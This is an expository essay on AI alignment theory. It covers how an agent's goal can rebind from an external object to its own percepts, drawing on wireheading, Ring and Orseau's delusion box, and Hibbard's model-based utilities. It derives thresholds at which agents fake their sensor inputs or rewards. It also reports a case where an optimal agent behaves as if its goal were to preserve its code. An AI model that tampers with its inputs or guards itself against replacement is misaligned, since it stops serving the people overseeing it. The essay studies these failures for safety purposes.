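# How an agent can redirect its goal from an external object to its own percepts when its world model changes

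## How an agent can come to value its own signal instead of the thing it signals

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. The goal may concern something outside the agent, as when a robot's goal is for there to be diamonds in a storeroom. The robot has to infer what is in the room from its camera images. A problem can arise when the robot improves its model of the world and finds that its old concept of "diamond" combined two things, the stone and the camera reading that the stone causes. The goal now has to refer to one or the other. If it refers to the reading, a photograph that produces the same reading will satisfy the goal as well as a real diamond.

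### Agents, percepts and world models

Researchers usually describe an agent as interacting with the world in time steps, taking an action and receiving a percept at each step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a percept as an observation and possibly a reward, which is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The actions and percepts so far make up the agent's history, which is all the evidence it has.

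The agent predicts its next percept using a world model, or ontology, made up of states, objects and rules. Capable agents generally need such a model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its way of choosing actions determines an estimate of how its environment responds to each action.

The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. An observation-based utility function depends only on percepts, and might count the steps at which the camera reads "diamond". A model-based utility function depends on the modelled world, and might count the steps at which a diamond is in the room. The two counts should match while the camera works and nobody interferes with it.

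The best-known agent of the observation-based kind is AIXI, an idealization due to Marcus Hutter. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as an agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and puts out percepts. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its history and favours the shorter ones among the rest, so that the weight of a history $h$ is

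$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \text{ reproduces } h} 2^{-|q|}$$

where $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. One extra bit halves a program's weight. This mixture is AIXI's world model, and AIXI plans with it for the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because the mixture is uncomputable, but it serves as a theoretical upper limit on what an agent could do. Its reward arrives as part of the percept, so the quantity it maximizes is a number in its own input.

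de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about the changes it will make in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The alternative that Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works out is to compute utility from the model the agent learns. That has a price. The designer must write the goal before the model exists, so the goal starts as a description, and something has to match the description to a part of the model later. That matching step is the binding of the goal.

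### Wireheading

The classic case of an animal working for a signal comes from rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, put an electrode into a rat's brain, missed the region he was aiming for, and noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had last received a shock. Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Thompson's *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's account of a test on a hungry rat. After 24 hours without food, the rat entered a T-shaped track that had mash at the end of both arms, and it received stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, never going on to the food.

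Olds then let the rats turn on the current themselves by stepping on a pedal. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes one rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down considerably over a long session.

Later retellings usually add that the rats starved. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) traces that claim to a series of older studies and disputes the conclusion that long stimulation ruins an animal's health. The rats in the 2015 study lost weight at first, then gained it back during up to six weeks of continuous stimulation. But the experimenters controlled the current, so those rats never had to choose between pressing a pedal and eating.

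Larry Niven coined the word "wireheading" in a 1969 science fiction novella about people with such wires in their own heads. AI researchers adopted it to mean raising the measured value of a goal by acting on the measurement instead of on what it measures. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the wider category of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen measure. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything may learn to drive in circles. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the robot really is moving forward and its sensors are working properly. It would be wireheading if the robot tampered with its odometer.

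Trained agents do this too. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had an internal need signal that they could relieve directly. In both tasks, they ended their episodes having relieved the need without solving the task, although solving it would have earned more reward at every setting checked. They returned to the task when relieving the signal carried a modest penalty.

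The signal drove the behaviour of both the rats and these agents from the start, so what their goals referred to did not change. A goal's shift from an external object to the agent's own percepts requires a change in the agent's world model.

### One variable becomes two

An ontology change replaces or refines a world model so that its old terms no longer match one thing each. de Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces its physics, the new model may not include atoms as basic objects, and the old goal is no longer well defined. He named this an ontological crisis. People have such crises too. A page on the online forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and must rebuild the aims that rested on it.

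As de Blanc notes, an agent whose utility depends only on percepts avoids an ontological crisis, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however the model changes. That stability also makes percepts an attractive substitute when the new model no longer contains the object of an agent's goal.

Suppose the robot's old model has a single variable, "diamond", which is 1 or 0 at each step, and the robot's utility is the number of steps at which the variable is 1. The refined model has two variables, "diamond present" and "sensor reads diamond". They agreed at every one of the robot's 1,000 past steps, with both equal to 1 on 400 steps and 0 on the other 600.

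The robot's past is worth 400 whether "diamond" refers to the thing in the world (the object reading) or to the agent's own signal or internal representation (the percept reading). Both readings fit the record perfectly, so each has likelihood 1 and the ratio between them is 1. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who began at nine to one in favour of the object reading is still at nine to one after 1,000 steps, and would be after a million more of the same kind.

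The reading and the presence of a diamond may still differ in the future. Suppose that over the next 100 steps, searching for diamonds would put one in front of the camera on 60 steps, while taping a photograph over the lens would keep the reading at 1 for all 100.

| Plan | Value on the object reading | Value on the percept reading |
|---|---|---|
| Search for diamonds | 60 | 60 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0 | 100 |

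A robot that is unsure which reading is right might average over them. If it gives the percept reading a weight $w$, the photograph is worth $100w$ and the search 60, so the robot keeps searching as long as $w$ stays below 0.6. But if the sensor can register up to ten diamonds at once and the photograph shows ten, the photograph is worth $1000w$ while the search is still worth 60, so the robot chooses the photograph once $w$ passes 0.06. Because signals are easy to inflate, a small doubt about the binding can decide what the robot does.

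The ambiguity is an instance of a more general fact, that two models can make identical predictions yet contain different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), who credit this point to the philosopher W. V. Quine, prove in *Natural Latents* when a hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from the hidden variables of the other. The guarantee requires that the observations be independent of one another given the variable's value, and that each observation alone be enough to determine that value. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas. A diamond that both a camera and a scale can detect might also qualify. This result helps with translating between models, but it does not resolve the ambiguity. If the camera image alone determines whether a diamond is present, then "diamond present"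 is a function of the camera image on the data so far, and the two differ only when conditions change.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which conditions change. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and one day the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. A system whose training objective concerns the actual wind will now rely on the other instruments, while one whose objective concerns the gauge will keep answering "no wind". Before the jam, the two gave the same answers. The paper's theorem is that no training by feedback on behaviour alone can guarantee a system that reports its real beliefs, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such training is to produce a system that misreports them.

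### The argument for letting the goal move

So far the percept reading is merely possible. There is also an argument that an agent would be within its rights to adopt it:

1. The role that the old term "diamond" played in the agent's predictions fixed what the term meant.
2. In the refined model, the signal fills that role at least as well as the object does.
3. So the goal may be bound to the signal.

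Premise 1 is quite plausible. A variable in a learned model has no stated definition, so we have to interpret it mostly from its connections to other variables and to percepts. De Blanc's method for translating goals, which matches the old model's predictions to the new model's, relies on a similar assumption. The obvious objection is that the designers meant stones, and that their intention, or the stones that caused the readings, also helped determine what the term means.

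On premise 2, the old model had one variable and no way to represent a fooled camera, so it would have set "diamond" to 1 if the camera had seen a photograph of a diamond. On that step, the variable would have matched the signal better than the object. But the old model may also have predicted the results of actions, for example that a diamond would still be there after the robot looked away and back. "Sensor reads diamond" does not behave like that. The perfect agreement over 1,000 steps may show only that the robot never looked away.

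The step to 3 also assumes that whatever fills the old role is acceptable to value. Some rebinding is harmless, as when an agent that valued carbon learns to identify it by the six protons in its nucleus, so a ban on all reinterpretation would go too far. But when the object and the signal fill the role equally well, this assumption permits valuing either one, so something else must decide between them. The deciding factor may be how easy the signal is to produce, which would be a suspect reason to choose it.

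The cases in the sections that follow test each premise, and the step to the conclusion, in agents of different designs.

### Three robots facing a photograph

Three robots might sit in front of the same photograph, with the same reading on their sensors, for quite different reasons.

The mistaken robot thinks the photograph is a diamond. Its goal is still about the object itself and its error is about the world, so it will go and look for diamonds once it sees the back of the photograph. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares this to someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it. The result may be disastrous, but it isn't wireheading.

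The robot originally valued stones. When its world model split the old variable into one for the stone and one for the camera reading, its goal attached to the reading. The robot knows it is looking at paper, because it taped the paper up itself, so better information will not restore its old goal and may make it better at controlling the camera. Tests run before the split would not have exposed the problem, because valuing the stone and valuing the reading still led to the same behaviour.

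The third robot has valued the reading since it was switched on, because its designers wrote the goal that way. Its model may have improved a great deal since then, but its goal has not changed. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents of this kind and argue that most of them will falsify their own inputs once they can. They describe such agents as interested "only in some inner value" and not in the environment itself.

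## The delusion box: agents whose goals are stated in observations

Most formal models place an agent outside its environment and connect the two only through actions and percepts. A real machine is part of its environment and can rearrange nearby objects, including its own sensors. For example, a robot that carries crates can also put something in front of its camera. Ring and Orseau model this by giving an agent complete control over its own input, and work out which goals would lead it to use that control.

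### An environment with a box in it

They divide the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, such as the storeroom and the diamonds. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and can alter each percept on its way through. If the inner environment sends out the percept $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

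where $d_t$ is a function from percepts to percepts. The agent writes this function itself. Each of its actions is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$, made up of a program for the box and an ordinary action, such as a movement, for the inner environment. The box starts with the identity function, which passes every percept on unchanged. A photograph over the lens corresponds to a constant function, because the agent receives "diamond" whatever the room contains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reuses the function $d$ for agents that are uncertain about their goal.

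At first the agent doesn't know that its actions have two parts. It has to learn this from experience, so it assigns a probability, $P(DB)$, to the box existing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise this probability as high as their argument requires.

Like AIXI, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. A horizon function determines how much each future step counts. The hypotheses can have any prior probabilities, so the arguments do not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs.

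Ring and Orseau define four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | Utility at a step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest percept, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts so far first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
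| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

In the last row, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that could have produced the history $h$. A percept that contradicts some of those hypotheses lowers $\rho(h)$, so this agent gains by ruling hypotheses out.

### When the reward-seeker switches

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it should do so depends on how sure it is that the box exists.

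If there is a box, using it earns 1 per step. If there isn't, the attempt earns at least 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least $P(DB)$. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If there is no box, honest work earns at most 1, so the value of honest work is at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB))$. The agent will certainly use the box once the first bound exceeds the second:

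$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time $P(DB)$ passes $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. An agent that averages 0.9 switches by the time $P(DB)$ passes $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. An agent that already earns the full reward never needs to switch.

These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation makes the box look as bad as possible and honest work as good as possible. If honest work yields a reward of $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.9. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, because the agent can send its usual action along with the box program, trying the box is worth $P(DB) + (1-P(DB))\,\bar r$. This is more than $\bar r$, so the agent should try the box whenever $P(DB) > 0$.

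The threshold also depends on the cap on rewards. If the box could give a reward of $R$ while unaltered rewards were still capped at 1, the threshold would be $1/(R + 1 - \bar r)$ by the same algebra. For $R = 1{,}000$ and $\bar r = 0.5$, that is about 0.001.

This agent has to overwrite only the reward, so the rest of each percept can pass through the box unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and take in information about the world.

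### A goal without a reward signal

The problem can arise without a reward signal. The goal-seeking agent has only a test that its percepts must pass, and it uses the delusion box too.

Suppose the robot meets its goal when its camera shows a diamond for three steps in a row. The honest plan takes seven steps to reach a diamond and three more to look at it, ten in all. The box can show the three images at once. Because each step of delay halves the value of success, the honest plan is worth at most $2^{-10}$, and the box is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-3}$. The robot uses the box once

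$$P(DB) > 2^{3-10} = 2^{-7} = \frac{1}{128}$$

which is a probability of about 0.8%. In general, if the shortest percept string that meets the goal has length $|o^+|$ and the honest plan takes $l$ steps, the threshold is $2^{|o^+|-l}$. Every extra step of honest work halves it.

The box attracts this agent because it is fast. A perfectly patient agent would gain nothing from the box if its honest plan were sure to work. If the plan instead succeeds with probability $q$, the patient agent prefers the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds $q$. Scarce diamonds lower $q$, so they would make the box attractive even to a patient agent.

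Unlike the reward-seeker, this robot has to replace the camera images themselves, and it can't see the storeroom while it does so.

### Predicting the world and learning about it

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a percept it has programmed itself is easy to predict. To explain why it would settle on the box before it had learned to predict the real world, Ring and Orseau argue that each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the total weight of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent makes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$.

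For example, suppose the environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/8, while the true environment, with all the detail of its storeroom, has a weight of 1/1,024. The agent should need about three errors to learn that there is a box, but it could need ten to learn the storeroom. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to show a constant image and avoids the other errors.

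In the same example, the knowledge-seeking agent gains more from looking at the storeroom than from using the box. Every environment with a box is consistent with the output of the agent's own program, so that output can't push $\rho(h)$ below 1/8. To bring it down towards 1/1,024, the agent has to look at the storeroom. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows the true environment, will not consistently use the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

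Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this holds only if the box cannot produce randomness. In Ring and Orseau's framework, each hypothesis is a program that determines what happens next, so the agent always learns something from a surprising percept. If a device produced random percepts, the agent would keep being surprised without learning anything.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis presenting simplified versions of AIXI and related agents that run in a web browser, showed the effect in two kinds of agent that sought improbable percepts. Both found a source of noise in a small grid and stopped exploring. A third kind explored normally. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* not to treat noise as information. Its utility is the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment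 it is in. In a separate test of 50 runs, it explored an average of 98.8% of a maze within 200 steps, against 86.9% and 72.7% for the other two.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That seems a stretch. Such an agent avoids the box because it wants information, so it is of little use to somebody who needs diamonds in a storeroom.

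### How strong the arguments are

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The algebra behind the two thresholds is sound given its assumptions. The most important assumption is that the agent explores until it is confident that the box exists. AIXI itself does not always explore enough to find the best course of action, so a real learner might miss the box for a long time. But a designer could hardly rely on this, because exploring too little would also make the agent miss better ways of doing its job.

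The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper lets the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement for the reinforcement-learning agent is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output zero. As long as the agent's own code is running, the box gives it a reward of 1 per step, so it can lose reward only if its code is replaced. The optimal agent then acts exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau think this holds more widely under reasonable circumstances, although the special case doesn't prove it. If they are right, an agent with a faked reward would still have a reason to watch for threats to its code, and could still observe them.

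### From a grid in a browser to trained agents

Aslanides also built a direct demonstration of wireheading. A simplified AIXI agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest integer the programming language can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the second tile comes within that range, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward.

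The agent headed for the tile before it had stepped on it, so its model must already have included what the tile does. In Ring and Orseau's terms, the demonstration starts with a high $P(DB)$. It confirms that a planning agent with this goal and this knowledge behaves as predicted, but it doesn't test whether an agent would discover such a tile for itself.

As late as November 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* described empirical demonstrations as limited. Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because doing so maximizes their utility. In a case their theory leaves out, the trained agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* settled for their need signal even though it was the worse choice, so making honest work more rewarding does not guarantee that a learner will do it. The total they could get from the signal had a provable cap, and having a signal they could fill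 themselves was worse than having no such signal.

### Stable goals and faked percepts

The thresholds depend on particular horizons and rewards, but the underlying vulnerability is more general. Suppose an agent's utility function $u$ depends only on its observations, and a room full of diamonds and a room with a photograph over the lens both produce the observation sequence $x$. The agent assigns both rooms the utility $u(x)$. With a better world model, it may know for certain which room it is in, but that knowledge can change only its estimate of which actions lead to $x$, not $u(x)$ itself. Improving the model therefore never makes the agent prefer the real diamonds for their own sake, and may help it find a quicker way to fake them.

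Better scoring of percepts doesn't remove the problem. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, an essay on reward functions, imagines one that rates every camera image as a wise and moral person would after long reflection. That person still couldn't say how good an entirely black image is, or whether an image of people dying is real or an expert fake. The argument covers only rewards that score the current percept or a short run of recent ones. The essay adds that the problem probably shrinks when percepts are rich, and that it disappears if the agent can observe the whole state of the world. Rich percepts help because they are harder to match by accident, but an agent that can program its entire input can still match them deliberately.

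Protecting the scoring mechanism helps only in part. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare two ways of using a reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the rewards it will receive, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where $\gamma$ discounts later steps. It can therefore gain by altering the reward signal, the function that computes it, or the percepts that the function scores. The alternative is to predict future actions and percepts and score them with the agent's present reward function $R_t$:

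$$\sum_k \gamma^k R_t(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_k o_k)$$

An agent of this kind gains nothing by planning to rewrite its reward function, because it scores its plans with the current one. It can still gain by faking its percepts. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, a surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime.

Goals stated in observations have the stability under ontology change that de Blanc notes. They are stable because the utility function does not refer to anything in the world model, which is also why agents with such goals are exposed to the delusion box.

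An observation-based utility function needs no translation after an ontology change, but it must assign the same value to all environments that produce the same percepts. A model-based utility function can assign those environments different values if the model distinguishes them. However, the agent must translate this function whenever an ontology change affects the terms it is written in, and each translation can go wrong.

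This stability depends on the agent's sensors staying the same. De Blanc assumes they do and leaves sensor replacement for later work. If the robot's goal is a certain pattern of pixels, switching to a camera with a different resolution would require translating the goal.

Once the robot's concept of "diamond" has split in two, its goal may settle on the camera reading. If it does, Ring and Orseau's arguments apply to the robot, and no later ontology change will force the goal back to the stones.

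### Utility functions without rewards

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI beyond its fixed reward channel to a much wider class of utility functions. They did this partly for safety, since maximizing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. In the new version, percepts need not contain a reward. The utility function assigns a number to a whole history of actions and percepts, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its mixture of hypotheses.

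The main condition is continuity, which means that a long enough opening stretch of a history must determine its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent gets a utility of $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, with no penalty for waiting. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step would always be better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function in their class.

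They also have to decide what utility to assign a history that breaks off, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time. They can either interpret this as the agent's death and give the finished history its own utility, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

An agent without a reward signal can still use the delusion box, as the goal-seeking agent does. Wyeth and Hutter's utilities are still functions of the interaction history, so they assign the same value to two environments that produce the same actions and percepts throughout. But the history includes actions as well as percepts, so a utility function can assign a lower value to a future in which the robot tapes up a photograph, even if every image shows a diamond. It is hard to know in advance which actions should lower the utility. Ring and Orseau's agent does not initially know that part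 of its action programs a box, and its designers may not know either.

A more flexible approach treats the history as evidence. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result. Her goal concerns something outside her percepts, but we can still score her history by the result she should expect, given everything she has done and seen. Faking a thank-you letter to herself would not raise that score, because she would know she had written it. Hibbard's reply to the delusion box also scores what the agent infers about the world from its actions and percepts together.

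## Hibbard's two agents: tying a goal to a variable in a learned model

An agent whose utility depends only on its percepts has a reason to use the delusion box. In 2012, Hibbard proposed putting a learned model between the percepts and the utility function. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them he believed they were resting, so he judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the house, not on seeing or hearing a happy dog. He thought an artificial agent could value things in the same way.

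### Computing utility in two steps

The agent begins by inferring a model from its history of actions and percepts. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent settles on one. The program may involve chance, so the agent weighs how probable each program $q$ makes the history $h$ against the program's length in bits, $|q|$:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

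It then computes utility from the internal states of the chosen program. The agent cannot see these states, and several sequences of them may fit the same history, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible sequence of internal states, and $u_q$ is a utility function written in terms of the model's variables.

Suppose the storeroom robot has learned that a diamond is present on 40% of steps, and its utility is 1 for each such step. If the lens is clear and the camera reads "diamond", the probability of a diamond is close to 1, and so is the utility. If the robot has taped a photograph over the lens, the camera gives the same reading, but the reading no longer carries information about the room, so the probability falls back to 0.4. The robot can tell the two cases apart only because its history includes its actions, in this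 case the taping.

The designer describes the goal in advance in what Hibbard calls a specification, which could be a text, an image, a sound or a table of numbers. One of his examples is a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith", and some property of it that matches "healthy". Hibbard doesn't work out how the matching would go, and assumes that recognition algorithms can do it. For its first $M$ steps, the agent follows a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment. It then binds the specification to its model and switches to its real goal. He thinks people do something similar when they learn a model of the world and attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

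### A goal about a variable the agent never sees

Hibbard illustrates the proposal with two toy worlds. One has three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$, and two sensors, which show $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if the previous $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they matched, except that this value is flipped 1% of the time. The agent also has a switch that makes both sensors show values it chooses. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

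With the switch off, the readings usually cycle through seven pairs. Two bits have only four combinations, so the sensors alone can't store the position in that cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes with the count intact, so some unobserved state must store it. Hibbard wrote a short program to try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He concludes that the agent will very probably learn the true model, in which the specification matches $r$.

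His Proposition 3 states that this agent will leave the switch off. Faking its readings would make it less accurate and bring no benefit. Since $r$ repeats the previous value of $s$, an agent that has just read $s$ knows $r$ exactly. If it used the switch on that step, it would have to infer $s$ from older readings and would be right 99% of the time. If it left the switch on, its success rate would fall towards 50%.

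### A goal about a variable the agent does see

In the other world, the goal concerns the very variable that the sensor shows, which makes it a closer match for the robot and its diamonds. There is one sensor, $o$, and again three hidden bits. Two of them, $r$ and $v$, only count to four over and over. The third, $s$, takes a new random value at the start of each count and holds it for four steps. The agent's action has three parts, a guess $a$, a switch $b$ and a value $c$. The sensor obeys

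$$o_t = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } b_t \text{ is on} \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so $b$ and $c$ together make up a small delusion box. The agent earns 1 at step $t$ if its previous guess, $a_{t-1}$, equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

The agent can find out during training that $o$ and $s$ are different. It waits for the reading to change, turns the switch on for a step or two to force the opposite reading, and turns it off again. The reading then returns to what it was before the agent turned the switch on. The agent had overwritten that value in the sensor, so the model needs another variable to store it. That variable is $s$, and Hibbard takes the specification to match $s$.

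An honest agent leaves the switch off. On three steps out of four, the next value of $s$ is the one it has just read, so its guess is certain to be right. On the remaining step $s$ takes a new random value, and the guess is right half the time. The average is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

An agent that keeps the switch on sees only its own $c$. Its knowledge of $s$ goes out of date at the next random draw, after which its guesses are right half the time and it averages 0.5 per step. The honest policy averages 0.375 more.

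The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent reads the sensor before it guesses. In Hibbard's general framework, the agent sends its whole action before that step's reading arrives, so it would also have to guess blindly at the second value in each run of four, and its average would be 0.75. It would still score higher than an agent that never takes an unaltered reading. But it needs only one unaltered reading in each run of four, so using the switch on the other three steps doesn't lower its score.

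### Why the agent looks, and when it stops

Hibbard concludes from the two worlds that, in general, an agent needs accurate estimates of the hidden variables to maximize a model-based utility function, so it has to keep observing. This is true of his examples partly because their goals reward correct guesses.

Suppose the goal were simply for $s$ to be 1, in the same world, where the agent cannot affect $s$. The agent expects 0.5 per step whether the switch is on or off. Forcing the sensor to show 1 does not raise this expectation, because the agent's model attributes the reading to the switch. Looking does not raise it either. Observation helps when the agent can act differently depending on what it sees, as the robot can when it finds the storeroom empty and fetches a diamond. A correctly bound model-based utility function therefore generally removes the reward for faking a reading, but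 the incentive to keep looking depends on the task.

Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without its sensors and so places no extra value on watching. He answers that our universe is not deterministic, which seems fair for any agent that acts in it.

He also admits that the specification may match nothing in the learned model, or may match several variables. The agent then either fails or keeps exploring in search of a match. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a specification. Hibbard expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough, since they can assume it contains people, businesses and crops. He offers two examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

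### What if the agent never touched its sensor?

In both worlds the agent learns about its switch before it binds its goal. Hibbard doesn't analyse an agent that learns about the switch afterwards. The following variation on his visible-variable world is not his, and it assumes that the modelling language lets a sensor variable depend on its own past value.

If the agent never turns the switch on during training, the reading $o$ equals $s$ at every step. A model can then leave out $s$ and specify that $o$ itself keeps its last value for four steps and then takes a new random one. This model gives the history the same probability as a model that contains $s$, but it doesn't need the rule that connects $s$ to $o$. If that rule takes ten bits, the model without it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the prior weight. The agent keeps only the most probable program, so its model doesn't contain $s$.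 The specification "the environment variable that is observed" now binds to $o$, and the agent earns 0.875 by guessing without using the switch.

Later the agent turns the switch on, perhaps by accident. The sensor follows $c$ until the switch goes off, when the old pattern resumes. The simplest adequate model now needs separate variables for $s$ and $o$, which the agent had represented with one variable because they agreed at every step of its training. The agent has to bind its goal again, but each candidate fits only half of the phrase. The hidden bit $s$ is an environment variable, but the agent doesn't observe it while the switch is on. The agent always observes $o$, but $o$ is now only its own input.

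The agent can still do no better than 0.875 if its goal refers to the object, $s$. But if the goal refers to the percept, $o$, the agent has a perfect strategy, which is to turn the switch on and copy its last guess into $c$, so that $o_t = c_t = a_{t-1}$ at every step.

| Plan | Average on the object reading | Average on the percept reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch off and predict | 0.875 | 0.875 |
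| Turn the switch on and copy the last guess | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that gives the percept reading a weight of $w$ values copying at $w + 0.5(1-w)$. This exceeds 0.875 once $w$ passes 0.75. The storeroom robot needed only a weight of 0.06 to choose an inflated photograph, but here the utility has a cap of 1 and honest work already earns most of it. The threshold falls as the honest task gets harder. If $s$ takes a new random value every $n$ steps, honest guessing earns $1 - 1/(2n)$, and the agent switches to copying once

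$$w > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With a new value at every step, $n = 1$, and any doubt at all is enough.

The record from before the discovery can't lower $w$, because both readings fit it perfectly. Hibbard would presumably choose $s$, as he does when the model has contained both variables from the start. A designer could add a rule to that effect to the specification, for example that a goal should always attach to the variable that causes the reading. Without such a rule, a programmer who leaves the utility function pointing at the variable named $o$ gets the percept reading by default.

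Hibbard's training period partly protects against this redirection. A designer who knows about the switch can make the agent try it before the goal is bound. But real sensors can fail or be fooled in more ways than anyone can try in advance, and Hibbard recommends that real agents continue learning after training. He notes that their bindings may then change, but doesn't say which changes would be right.

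### The variable inside the agent

Besides $s$ and $o$, the goal could be a variable in the agent's model. Hibbard specifies that his utility function refers to this variable and not to the one in the environment. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay, similarly describes human values as a function of the hidden variables in a person's model of the world. The essay places the conceptual difficulty in specifying what those variables refer to, not in the values themselves.

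If an agent's world model includes its own computer, it will include a memory cell that holds the agent's estimate of $s$. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies utility functions by whether they concern actions, observations, environmental states or internal states. In the visible-variable world, $s$ is an environmental state, $o$ is an observation and the memory cell is an internal state. All three agree after an accurate reading. A goal that referred to the cell would be easier to satisfy than one that referred to the sensor, because the agent could write the value it wanted directly into its own memory.

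Whether an agent with Hibbard's kind of goal would overwrite the cell depends on how it scores the plan. If it uses its present model to predict $s$ itself, overwriting the cell leaves $s$ unchanged and makes its next guess worse. If it predicts the number that its utility calculation will output later, overwriting the cell scores very well. Hibbard's formulas use the first method. They also leave the agent's memory out of the environment, so the problem can't arise in his examples, but it could arise in the extension he suggests, where the agent's model would include its own hardware.

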